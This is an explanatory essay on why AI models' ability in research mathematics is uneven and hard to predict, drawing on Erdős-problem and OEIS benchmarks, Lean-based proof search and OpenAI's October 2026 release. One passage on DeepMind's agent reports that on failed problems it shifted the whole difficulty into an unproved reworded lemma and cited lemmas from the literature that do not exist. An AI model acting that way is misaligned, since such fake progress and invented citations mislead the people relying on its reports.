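# Why AI capability in research mathematics is uneven and hard to predict

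## What it means for mathematical ability to be uneven and unpredictable

Research mathematics is the search for new mathematical facts and their proofs. People did nearly all of it until 2025, but AI models now do a growing share, though erratically. They have settled conjectures (proposed statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted) that specialists had worked on for decades. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Mathematicians who dislike how AI companies approach mathematics do not dispute the models' ability. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners called the companies' push to solve problems as a benchmark detrimental to mathematics, but they also wrote that models "can solve major outstanding problems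 in many fields of mathematics".

The same models fail at things their users call easy. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, said in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* that hardly anyone with mathematical training would make so many basic errors while also coming up with subtle, original and correct ideas. Kevin Buzzard notes in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his blog, Xena, that OpenAI published 722 AI-written mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them on open problems, and has since retracted three because of a sign error. People make sign errors too, and three papers in 722 is not many, but it is odd to find such an error in the same batch as answers to questions that had stumped the experts.

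Ability is uneven, or "jagged", when it is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find similar or easier. It is unpredictable when nobody can tell in advance which tasks those will be. A pocket calculator is extremely uneven, since it multiplies better than any human and cannot prove anything. But it is predictable, because people know what it can and cannot do. The mathematical ability of AI models is both uneven and unpredictable.

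### What research mathematicians do

Much of a mathematician's work comes before any proof, in finding a question worth asking and stating it precisely. A proof of a large theorem usually runs through lemmas, smaller statements that each carry part of the argument, and choosing the lemmas can take more insight than proving them. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, a 2026 test of AI models on open problems, quotes Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto making this point about his own research. If the original statement is false, the mathematician looks instead for a counterexample, an object for which the statement fails.

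Once a proof exists, others have to check and understand it. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026) splits "solving a problem" into five stages: produce a proof, verify it, explain it clearly, get other mathematicians to digest and accept it, and work it into the standard theory of the field. He thinks the last stage is the most valuable and the hardest to automate. Mathematical research also includes theory building, which means creating the definitions, concepts and questions that organise a field.

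Most tests of AI in mathematics cover only proving statements that a person has already chosen. There is little evidence about other parts of mathematical research. Quanta Magazine reports that five mathematicians used Google DeepMind's system AlphaEvolve to maximise a quantity attached to permutations. The system wrote a short program that contained a structure nobody had asked about, but the mathematicians were the ones who recognised it when they read the program.

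### Language models, agents and Lean

A language model is a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue a passage one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and reason at length before answering. It normally picks each word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs.

An agent is a model that works through many steps on its own, using tools. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI and Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at Manchester, uses a typical agent. Bloom curates a website of problems posed or popularised by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős, and he picked the 68 conjectures he judged most interesting and difficult from those still open in August 2026. For each conjecture, the model gets a command line, a text editor, algebra software,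 an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers and a proof checker. It can delegate parts of the job to subagents and keep notes and a to-do list. It stops when it has a proof or a disproof, or has used up $300 or 72 hours.

The proof checker is Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Thomas Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Such proofs can use Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems. Writing formal proofs used to be slow and tedious. Hales reports that the one for the Kepler conjecture, on how densely spheres can be packed, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's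 Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Mitchell Taylor, 2026) explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading model can use it to write formal proofs of the results in their own papers.

When Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Whether the formal statement is the one the author had in mind is a separate matter, and Lean does not check it. Buzzard's example is a two-line attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

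*for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.*

The statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, and would also accept a very short "disproof of Fermat's Last Theorem" based on it.

Any competent Lean user would catch that one. Other cases are harder to catch, because the statement itself can depend on thousands of lines of definitions that no human has vetted. The code may also concern a different theorem. Of the 290 results that OpenAI released with Lean code in October, Buzzard counts around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI had not said that it did).

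Careful users therefore check the statement separately from the proof. For the Riemann hypothesis, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists four checks. Experts had already vetted the statement, which was part of Mathlib. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that the theorem the code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement, and several independent programs re-checked the proof in case Lean had a bug.

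### Two senses of "hard"

AI capability in mathematics is uneven when how hard problems are for people only weakly matches how hard they are for a model. We can judge how hard a problem is for people by the years of failed effort that competent people have put into it. For a model, we use its success rate, which is the share of all attempted problems that it solves, counting unreported attempts. On a single problem, the success rate is the share of independent runs that succeed.

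The number of years a problem has been open is a poor guide to how hard it is for mathematicians. Bloom points out that many of the Erdős problems AI solved first were obscure, that mathematicians had forgotten them until his website revived them, and that they could be solved with small changes to well-known techniques. A problem may stay open for sixty years because people neglected it. He therefore chose the 68 problems by hand, and he admits that the choice is personal and favours the topics he likes most.

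Even so, the match on his list is weak. Its oldest problem, from 1931, concerns sets of *n* whole numbers between 1 and *N* in which no two different selections have the same sum. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) have this property, with *N* equal to half of 2ⁿ. Erdős conjectured that *N* could never be smaller than this by more than some fixed factor. The best human construction reduced *N* to about 0.22 times 2ⁿ. A pre-release version of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra refuted the conjecture by proving that *N* can be less than any given fraction of 2ⁿ, however small. In the same series of experiments, it failed on 63 of the other conjectures, most of which are more recent. All 68 are hard for people, so the list covers only the top of the human scale of difficulty, while Schmitt's basic errors come from the bottom.

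The word "jagged" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023), a field experiment with 758 management consultants. It found that GPT-4 improved their work on some tasks and worsened it on others that seemed about as difficult. On a business case chosen to be beyond the model's ability, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. By January 2026 the word was being applied to mathematics, in a podcast with Litt that Epoch AI's *AI in math* page lists as "AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time".

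### Three kinds of unpredictability

It is hard to guess which problems on a list a given model will solve. For example, two of Bloom's 68 conjectures are very similar. Both concern the largest number of edges a network of *n* points can have while avoiding some forbidden pattern, a number that for the patterns in question grows roughly like a power of *n*. One conjecture holds that every fraction from 1 up to (but not including) 2 occurs as the exponent for some pattern. The other holds that only fractions occur. GPT-6 Astra proved the first and made no progress on the second. The first calls for building examples and the second for ruling things out, but that difference alone doesn't explain the result, because the model also proved or disproved three conjectures on the list by ruling things out. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Timothy Gowers (2026) looked for a crisp classification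 that would fit the known successes and wrote that he did not have one.

**Across runs.** Adamczewski and Bloom also ran GPT-6 Astra repeatedly on the same problems, often with larger budgets than the benchmark allows. It settled one conjecture in all six attempts, costing from $47 to $271, and another in all four. It settled the 1931 problem in two of four attempts, and each of two other conjectures in one of three. A failed run may therefore be only weak evidence that the model can't settle a problem. If a model has a one-in-three chance of success on each run, three runs will all fail about 30% of the time.

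Bad luck does not explain most of the failures, though. Of the 63 conjectures the model never solved, it attempted 56 between two and five times each, for 172 attempts in all. If each attempt had even a 2% chance of success, all 172 would fail only about 3% of the time. Luck seems to decide the outcome only for a fairly narrow band of problems, between a few that this model solves every time and a great many that it almost never solves.

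Older models varied in the same way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs of GPT-5 Pro, a model from 2025, on 48 research-level problems with known answers. Both runs had the same score, six problems solved, but together they solved eight, so only four problems were common to both.

Mathematical ability can change unpredictably from one model to the next. Of the five models in the main *FrontierMath Erdős* test, four solved no problems and GPT-6 Astra solved two. The four scores of zero gave no indication that the next model would solve two problems, or which two. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page reports that people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's October release.

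A jump in ability between models can also be partly an illusion. In August, after OpenAI announced that Astra had solved ten major problems, users gave one of them, a question in group theory, to two models that were already on sale, and both found a proof. Zvi Mowshowitz collects such reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* and infers that the older models already had the ability but nobody had asked them to use it. The reports are remarks on social media, and the users had the advantage of knowing which problem to pick. Still, they suggest that a model may be able to solve a problem well before any model is known to have solved it.

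### What "AI can do mathematics" leaves open

Many disagreements about AI in mathematics are over claims that leave out specifics. Tao makes this explicit with a template he calls the AI Capability Conjecture: before long, *some* AI tools, at *some* cost and with *some* human supervision, will manage *some* research tasks in *some* fields, with *some* success rate and at *some* level of quality. One can fill in each "some" from Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark or from First Proof, a project Tao cites in which mathematicians contribute problems they have solved themselves but never posted online.

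| Blank | First Proof, second batch | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Any of four AI systems, with models public by 28 May 2026 | A pre-release GPT-6 Astra |
| Cost | Tens to hundreds of dollars per problem | At most $300 per problem |
| Supervision | Organisers ran the systems themselves | None |
| Task | Prove results that already have a short, unpublished proof | Prove or disprove open conjectures |
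| Field | A wide range | Mostly number theory and combinatorics |
| Success rate | 7 of 10 | 2 of 68 |
| Quality | Expert referees asked for minor revisions at most | Lean accepted the proof; clarity did not count |

Two people may agree on every entry in the table, yet the one with the left-hand column in mind will say that AI can do research mathematics and the one with the right-hand column in mind will say that, with rare exceptions, it cannot. Progress between May and August does not explain the gap, because the newer model has the lower score. The difference in tasks explains much more of it, since the left-hand problems have short proofs that one mathematician had already found, while nobody had solved the right-hand problems. The way of counting also matters. First Proof's seven are problems that at least one of four systems solved, while the two in the other column come from one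 model with one attempt at each problem. Counting every attempt that Adamczewski and Bloom made with GPT-6 Astra raises the two to five, and raises the total cost from about $20,000 to more than $220,000.

Supervision alone can turn a failure into a success. In October 2025, Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, asked ChatGPT to settle a 42-year-old question about an optimisation method. It kept giving him incorrect proofs, he told Quanta Magazine, but they contained some correct steps. Ryu checked each proof, kept the correct steps and fed them back to ChatGPT. After about 12 hours of work over three days, he had a proof of a simplified version, and the full result followed a few days later.

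Outsiders often cannot tell how frequently an AI system fails or what its successes required. Tao complains that companies announce successes but not failures, and leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) found the prompts for only ten of the proofs in OpenAI's October release.

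## How many open problems models solve when given a whole list

News about AI in mathematics is almost entirely about successes. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* lists three from May to August 2026. An OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. A mathematician at Anthropic announced that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps. Then OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems on a single day.

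These reports show that models can solve some very hard problems, but they don't include how often the models fail. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes the August results as "a selection of ten", and the company said each cost less than $2,000. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". If the model tried only those ten problems, its success rate was 100% and each solution cost at most $2,000, but if it tried a thousand, its success rate was 1% and each solution cost up to $200,000, counting failed attempts.

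Measuring a model's success rate on open problems requires giving it a whole list and reporting every outcome. Google DeepMind did this in December 2025 with Aletheia, an agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Aletheia solved four open Erdős problems on its own in a study of 700, a success rate of 0.6%.

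People had to read many candidate solutions to find the four successes. *LeanMarathon* (2026), a paper on translating AI-found proofs into Lean, reports that DeepMind graded 200 of the candidates and found only 13 (6.5%) "meaningfully correct". Even a correct proof may not settle an open problem. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro proved Erdős problem 397, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* recounts that the problem had already appeared in a 2012 test for choosing China's olympiad team.

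### DeepMind's search for formal proofs

A second DeepMind team avoided most of the reading by accepting only proofs in Lean. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes several agents, the simplest of which works in a loop. It starts with a Lean file that contains the conjecture and the word "sorry", which Lean accepts as a placeholder for a missing proof. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the file, often by splitting the conjecture into lemmas with a "sorry" under each. Lean compiles the file after every edit and returns any error messages, which the model uses to make the next edit. If a session ends with gaps remaining, the model adds a comment to the file with its findings so far, and a new session starts from there. The loop ends when the file compiles without any "sorry" and a separate program confirms that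 the model has not altered the conjecture.

The team's full agent runs ten of these loops in parallel, sharing a pool of unfinished proofs. Lean can accept or reject a proof but can't score an incomplete one, so a cheaper model ranks the unfinished proofs by plausibility, clarity and novelty. The loops then mostly continue from the highest-ranked ones. They can also send individual gaps to AlphaProof, a DeepMind system trained to prove statements in Lean.

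In early February 2026 the team ran the full agent on all 353 statements of Erdős problems in a public library of conjectures written in Lean. It settled nine, or 2.5%. The team did not choose the problems, although the library's contributors probably favoured ones that are easy to state in Lean.

Even the figure of nine depends on how one counts. Adamczewski and Bloom note that the nine statements belong to seven problems, because the library splits some problems into parts and includes variants. They consider four of the seven unambiguously solved, and a fifth solved on one reading of the word "density". The agent settled two of the three parts of the sixth problem and only a variant of the seventh.

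One of the clear successes is problem 125, open since 1996. It concerns the numbers that use only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3, and those that use only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether the sums of one number from each set always make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to *N*, once *N* is large. The agent proved that they do not, because for some arbitrarily large *N* the share is as close to zero as one likes. Its proof uses the fact that some powers of 3 lie close to powers of 4.

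Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined a random sample of the failures. The agent often moved the whole difficulty into one lemma, which was the conjecture slightly reworded, and left it unproved with a "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Telling it not to do this did not help. In several cases it relied on lemmas that it described as established results from the literature but that did not exist. Lean does not accept an argument with such gaps as a proof, whereas in a prose proof a reader would have had to notice them.

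The team's other list came from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences and conjectures about them. The agent proved 44 of the 492 conjectures (9%). The higher rate is unsurprising, since the team had asked Gemini to pick conjectures that were interesting but not famous, and good candidates for automated proof.

The team estimates that the Erdős solutions cost a few hundred dollars per problem, but notes that this excludes the cost of finding out which problems the agent could solve. If each of the 353 attempts cost $300, the total would be about $106,000, or almost $12,000 for each statement settled. The true figure may well be higher, because the agent ran 3,000 sessions on a problem before giving up.

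After the search, the team gave the nine solved statements to the simple loop, with 100 independent attempts at each, and it solved all nine. The full agent cost about twice as much on most of them, but it was two to five times cheaper on two of the hardest, problems 125 and 138. When the team divided the loop's 100 attempts at problem 125 into ten groups of ten, only one group contained a proof, while the full agent succeeded in five runs out of ten. The loop also needed a strong model, and it solved none of the nine when either of two smaller Gemini models replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. AlphaProof on its own also solved none.

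This comparison could not reveal whether the simple loop can solve problems the full agent missed, because the team never ran it on the other 344 statements. We can conclude only that, with 100 attempts per problem, the simple loop would solve at least nine of the 353.

### The same model on different lists

In August, *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) tested simple agents more fully, giving the same 492 OEIS conjectures to ordinary language models with a command line, a text editor and Lean. With a limit of $50 per conjecture, Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 (30%), more than three times as many as DeepMind's full agent. GPT-5.5 settled 26% and Gemini 3.5 Flash 22%.

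The improvement probably comes more from the models than from the agent's design. Claude Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the Gemini model that DeepMind used. On a random sample of 100 conjectures, Adamczewski also tried a more elaborate agent and gave some agents an offline library of mathematics papers, and neither made a difference. Some of the 147 may be easier than their proposers intended, because a mistake in translating a conjecture into Lean tends to make it easier to settle. DeepMind's team checked its 44 for such mistakes, while Adamczewski used the translations as they were.

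Claude Opus 4.8's successful runs cost an average of $10. Including the failed runs, which typically used the whole $50 budget, each solution cost around $127. That is still about a hundredth of the estimate for DeepMind's Erdős search.

Newer models did slightly better again. With a limit of $200, Claude Fable 5 settled 44% of the random sample and GPT-5.6 Sol 43%. The same two models settled none of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, where they had $300 for each. Both tests come from the same organisation, require Lean, and accept either a proof or a disproof. They differ mainly in their problems. Bloom picked his 68 for difficulty and interest, while Adamczewski thinks that most of the OEIS conjectures have received little attention. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the OEIS conjectures, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence lists no links or references.

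The claim "this model solves 44% of open problems" means very little unless the reader knows which problems the model tried and what budget it had. A company could truthfully report almost any success rate by choosing a suitable list.

### OpenAI's October release

Of the lists whose total number of problems is known, OpenAI's is the largest. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the 722 papers released on 6 October 2026 to an "internal frontier model". TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company sorted the papers into 372 groups of results and had given the model about 4,000 problems. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026) adds that the model attempted these problems during testing. If each group corresponds to one problem, the model solved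 about 9.3% of them.

That figure counts partial solutions as successes. Leech and colleagues, who went through the release in its first four days, report that by OpenAI's account about 234 of the 372 problems (63%) are fully solved. For about 100 more (27%), the model settled only special cases. Counting only full solutions, the success rate across the whole list is 5.9%.

A stricter count would include only results with a complete proof in Lean. Leech and colleagues put these at 42%, or about 156 of the 372, which gives a success rate of 3.9%. (Buzzard's figure of 290 results with Lean code is higher, perhaps because OpenAI added more code later or because he counted papers instead of groups.) This count is too strict as a measure of what the model can do, since most published mathematics has no Lean proof either. But the results without one are less certain, and OpenAI warns in its repository's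 notes that they may contain errors (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*).

By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired another 14. Leech and colleagues call repairs normal for mathematics at this level, and 17 faulty proofs is a small number among so many papers. But that count covers only the first four days, when hardly anyone could have read more than a few of the papers closely.

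Chen also reports that OpenAI's notes estimate each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Leech and colleagues very roughly put the cost of this at $100 to $1,000. At least one result did not come from the standard procedure and probably took far more computing. It is a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they could lie, which is a step towards the Riemann hypothesis.

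The three-hour average covers only the problems that produced results. If the model spent as long on each problem it failed to solve, the whole list took 12,000 hours. That is 32 hours per result, at a cost of between $1,100 and $11,000 each. The upper end is close to the $10,000 per solution that Adamczewski and Bloom calculate for their benchmark.

Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. This means that most did not involve a large team of agents or a mathematician guiding the model towards the answer, but OpenAI could still have sent the same prompt several times before getting a proof.

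Leech and colleagues describe the October rate as "insanely impressive" but lower than the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. Their one-line comparison doesn't describe the problems behind the 45%, so the drop is hard to interpret. The same model's rate can vary widely between lists: Claude Fable 5 scored 44% on one and zero on another in the same summer. OpenAI's model may have done worse in October just because the list was longer and harder.

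### Did the model do better on important problems?

In the October release, the model may have done better on the most important problems than on the rest. This would be surprising, since important problems have usually resisted the most effort. Leech and colleagues report that 90 of the results concern problems on an AI-ranked list of the "top 500" in mathematics. If the model attempted all 500, it succeeded on 18% of them, compared with 282 of the other 3,500 problems, or 8%.

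It is unclear whether the model attempted all 500, but any problems it skipped would widen the gap. For example, if it attempted 300 of the 500, its success rate on those would be 30%, and its success rate on the remaining 3,700 would be 7.6%. The 18% rate is therefore a minimum, as long as the 90 results answer 90 different problems on the list.

A more serious worry is that OpenAI may have left out results it thought too minor to publish. The August release was openly a selection, and it is unclear whether the October one was too. An 18% success rate on the other 3,500 problems would mean 630 solutions, so OpenAI would have had to hold back about 350, nearly as many as it published, for the gap to disappear. That is a lot, but it is possible for a company that wants to show mathematicians its most interesting work.

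There are other possible explanations. OpenAI may have used more computing power on famous problems, as it seems to have done for the zeta function. The 90 may include special cases, which are easier to find for a broad and famous conjecture than for a narrow one. And an AI's judgment of importance may reflect how much people have written about a problem, which would also give the model more material to work with. The figures make it unlikely that importance greatly reduced the model's chance of solving a problem, but they are too weak to establish that it increased that chance.

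### Two tools with the same average

A user can't tell from a success rate, even a complete and honest one, how the chance of success varies from problem to problem. Suppose two imaginary tools each solve 10% of a list in one run. The *uniform* tool has a 10% chance of solving each problem. The *all-or-nothing* tool always solves the same tenth of the problems and never solves the rest.

If a tool has a chance *p* of solving a problem on each independent run, the chance that at least one of *n* runs succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For ten runs of the uniform tool, this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Extra runs don't help the all-or-nothing tool.

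| | Uniform tool | All-or-nothing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in one run | 10% | 10% |
| Solved at least once in three runs | 27% | 10% |
| Solved at least once in ten runs | 65% | 10% |
| Share of one run's successes that a second run repeats | 10% | 100% |

Running a tool again after a failure makes sense if it has the same chance of solving every problem on the list, but if it always solves some problems and never solves the others, it makes more sense to try a different problem. A single run through the list can't distinguish these cases, but a second run can, because it reveals how many of the same problems the tool solves again.

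Real tools fall somewhere in between, with a different chance of success on each problem. For a given average, repeated runs help most when all the chances are equal and least when every chance is either 0 or 1. If 9.3% is the October model's success rate for one run, we can conclude from that figure alone only that ten runs through the same 4,000 problems would solve between 372 and about 2,500 of them.

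Repeated runs suggest that current models are closer to solving a given problem every time or never than to having the same chance on every problem. In Epoch AI's second run, GPT-5 Pro again solved four of the six problems it had solved before. With the same overall success rate spread evenly across the problems, it would have repeated fewer than one on average. GPT-6 Astra's results were similarly concentrated. Adamczewski and Bloom recorded 14 successes across all its attempts at 68 conjectures, and ten of those were on just two conjectures.

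Results at larger budgets allow a rougher version of the same test. Claude Opus 4.8 settled 30% of the OEIS conjectures for at most $50 each. If it had a 30% chance on every conjecture, $200 would buy four attempts at each and settle 76% of them. The best result at $200 was 44%, from a newer model. One long run isn't quite the same as four short ones, but the shortfall is large. Adamczewski found that the share of conjectures settled rises by only about ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. We would expect such slow growth if some conjectures are easy for a model, some are out of its reach, and the rest are spread thinly between.

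The problems in between still matter, because a single run of an agent misses most of those it has a low chance of solving. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran their full agent ten more times on each of the nine Erdős statements it had solved, it succeeded at least eight times on seven of them. It solved problem 125 five times and problem 152 only once. If its chance on problem 152 is really one in ten, the original search was lucky to solve it and probably failed on other problems with similar odds, since one would expect about nine failures for every success.

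One can correct for this by counting each solved statement as one divided by the agent's chance of solving it, so that problem 152 counts as ten and problem 125 as two. The total for all nine suggests that the agent could solve about 18 of the 353 statements, if the repeat runs had the same chance of success as the original ones. But more than half of the 18 comes from problem 152, and the estimate of the agent's chance on that problem is very rough because it is based on one success in ten runs.

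## Which hard problems models solve, and the explanations proposed

If a model solves a few problems nearly every time and most others never, the two groups presumably differ in some way. In an essay published a few days after OpenAI announced its ten solutions in August 2026, Gowers ruled out some simple explanations but could not say what the difference is. More evidence has become available since then.

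Mathematicians have offered four main explanations for which hard problems models solve. Models may be good at finding counterexamples, they may solve problems that people neglected, they may combine known techniques from distant fields, or they may be good at solving stated problems but weaker at building theories. A geometry problem that an OpenAI model settled in May 2026 comes up in discussions of all four.

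### The unit distance problem

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a unit square grid gives about 2*n*. A finer grid can give more. If its lines are 1/√5 apart, each point is one unit from the eight points a chess knight could reach from it, because 1² + 2² = 5. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (Emmerich, 2026) counts 1,848 unit distances in such a grid of 529 points, about 3.5 per point. Replacing 5 with 65 gives sixteen moves instead of eight, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

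Erdős used this idea to get *n* to the power 1 + *c*/log log *n* pairs, where *c* is a constant. The exponent falls very slowly towards 1 as *n* grows. He conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, which would mean that for any fixed exponent above 1, such as 1.001, the number of pairs is less than *n* to that power once *n* is large enough. Most experts agreed, although the best proven upper limit, from 1984, has an exponent of 4/3.

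OpenAI (2026) gave the problem to a general-purpose reasoning model as part of a collection of Erdős problems. The model refuted the conjecture by proving that some fixed exponent above 1 is achievable for arbitrarily large *n*.

Its construction starts from the grid, whose points can be written as complex numbers *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Some primes split into two factors among these numbers, for example 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Choosing one factor from each of *t* such primes and multiplying them gives roughly 2ᵗ numbers with the same absolute value. Each corresponds to a direction in which grid points lie the same distance apart. Getting more directions takes more primes, and therefore larger primes and a larger grid.

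The model replaced *a* + *bi* with richer number systems, called number fields, in which a prime can split into many more factors. In *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), a post on his blog, What's new, Tao gives a rough calculation of the gain. Each number field has a degree *D*, which is 2 for the original grid. With *t* primes of size about *T*:

*directions ≈ 2^(Dt/2) and points n ≈ T^(Dt/2), so directions ≈ n^(log 2 / log T).*

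Erdős kept *D* at 2 and increased *t*. Because the number of small primes is limited, this increases *T*, and the gain in the exponent shrinks to zero. The model instead increased *D* while keeping the primes fixed, so *T* and the gain stay constant.

The calculation is optimistic, because number fields of high degree bring complications that can cancel the gain, such as numbers that may factorise in more than one way. The model used Golod–Shafarevich towers, a construction from the 1960s that supplies an infinite sequence of number fields in which these losses stay small enough. The points then form a lattice in a space of many dimensions, and the last step projects part of that lattice onto the plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* calls the result a "shadow" and reports that, according to OpenAI's Mehtaab Sawhney, it is too difficult to draw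 even for a small number of points.

The model's proof did not give a value for the exponent. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians simplified the argument and got an exponent about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ above 1. Will Sawin of Princeton, one of the nine, raised it to 1.014 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Emmerich, who is not a number theorist, tuned Sawin's parameters with an evolutionary algorithm and reached 1.0152 in less than ten minutes on an ordinary computer. Using larger sets of primes raised the exponent to 1.031. In early July Tao's post gave the record as about 1.0358, though Emmerich mentions reports of slightly more than 1.036. The true value is unknown but is at most 4/3.

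Gowers, one of the nine mathematicians, would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. Litt called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks a similar group of experts could have found a counterexample a month earlier, in about the time the nine spent studying the model's, if anyone had asked them to look for one. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for one using number fields of bounded degree and got nowhere. He thought that letting the degree grow was "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Sawin explains that the obvious route is discouraging because any single number field gives Erdős's old bound again, so nothing suggests that the choice of field matters.

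### Are models good at counterexamples?

The model's arrangement of points is a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture, and nearly all the most famous problems that models had settled by August 2026 were settled in a similar way. Gowers names three others, including the Jacobian conjecture and the question of whether every group is sofic. The Jacobian conjecture held that if a polynomial map stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, then another polynomial map reverses it. Claude found a map for which this fails. A group is an algebraic system of the kind that describes symmetries, and it is sofic if permutations of finite sets can approximate it as closely as one likes. OpenAI's August results included the first known group that is not sofic.

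Gowers's last example comes from Ramsey theory. If every pair of points in a large enough set is joined by a line in one of *k* colours, some triangle must have all three sides the same colour. With two colours, six points are enough. OpenAI's model proved that the number needed grows faster than exponentially as *k* increases.

If models have a talent for counterexamples, they should settle false conjectures much more often than true ones. Checking this requires deciding what counts as a counterexample, which Gowers found surprisingly hard. He considers Vinogradov's theorem that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The opposite claim is that for every number *N*, some odd number larger than *N* is not such a sum. Vinogradov refuted this claim by proving that it fails for some *N*, which is logically a counterexample. But nobody sees the theorem that way, because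 the hard part was finding the three primes.

Gowers contrasts this with Efim Gluskin's 1981 proof that two *n*-dimensional spaces with different notions of length can be about as unlike each other as a known upper limit allows. Gluskin's theorem has nearly the same logical form as Vinogradov's, but mathematicians regard his pairs of randomly generated spaces as examples.

Whether an object counts as a counterexample also depends on what people expected. Gowers is inclined to use the word only if the object disproves something that mathematicians had good reason to believe. He doubts that many experts strongly believed every group was sofic, so he considers the non-sofic group an example, though OpenAI's paper calls it a counterexample. He had no firm view about the Ramsey numbers either. By this standard, only two of his four cases are clearly counterexamples. But what mathematicians used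 to believe about the answer can hardly have a direct effect on whether a model can solve the problem.

Later results do not fit the counterexample explanation well. Leech and colleagues classify only 78 of the 372 results (21%) in OpenAI's October release as counterexamples, so models are not limited to them. Models may still be better at finding counterexamples than at solving other problems, but we can't tell because nobody has counted how many of the roughly 4,000 problems a counterexample would settle. If the number is 400, the model found 20% of the possible counterexamples and solved 8% of the other problems. If it is 1,000, the rates are 8% and 10%, and the model has no advantage on counterexamples.

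Gowers also observed that the strongest theorems models had proved mostly fell short of their strongest counterexamples. That was true in August but soon changed. The October release included a proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. Another paper in the release showed that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. In November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. A single zero in the wrong place would have been a counterexample, but none exists, so a model that was good only at finding counterexamples could not have settled the question.

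### Problems that people neglected

Many of the first Erdős problems AI solved were obscure, and some people concluded that all the remaining ones were easy problems nobody had tried. Bloom disagreed, and on 16 April 2026 he published a list of his top ten Erdős problems to show how much work some of them had attracted. The list included the unit distance problem, which OpenAI's model solved about a month later.

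That problem was not neglected, which counts against the explanation that models mainly solve neglected problems. Erdős returned to it many times and eventually offered $500 for a proof or disproof. Noga Alon writes, in a paper with colleagues, that probably every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about it. Neglect also doesn't explain why the Riemann hypothesis stayed open for 167 years. The October results also give no sign that a model does worse on important problems.

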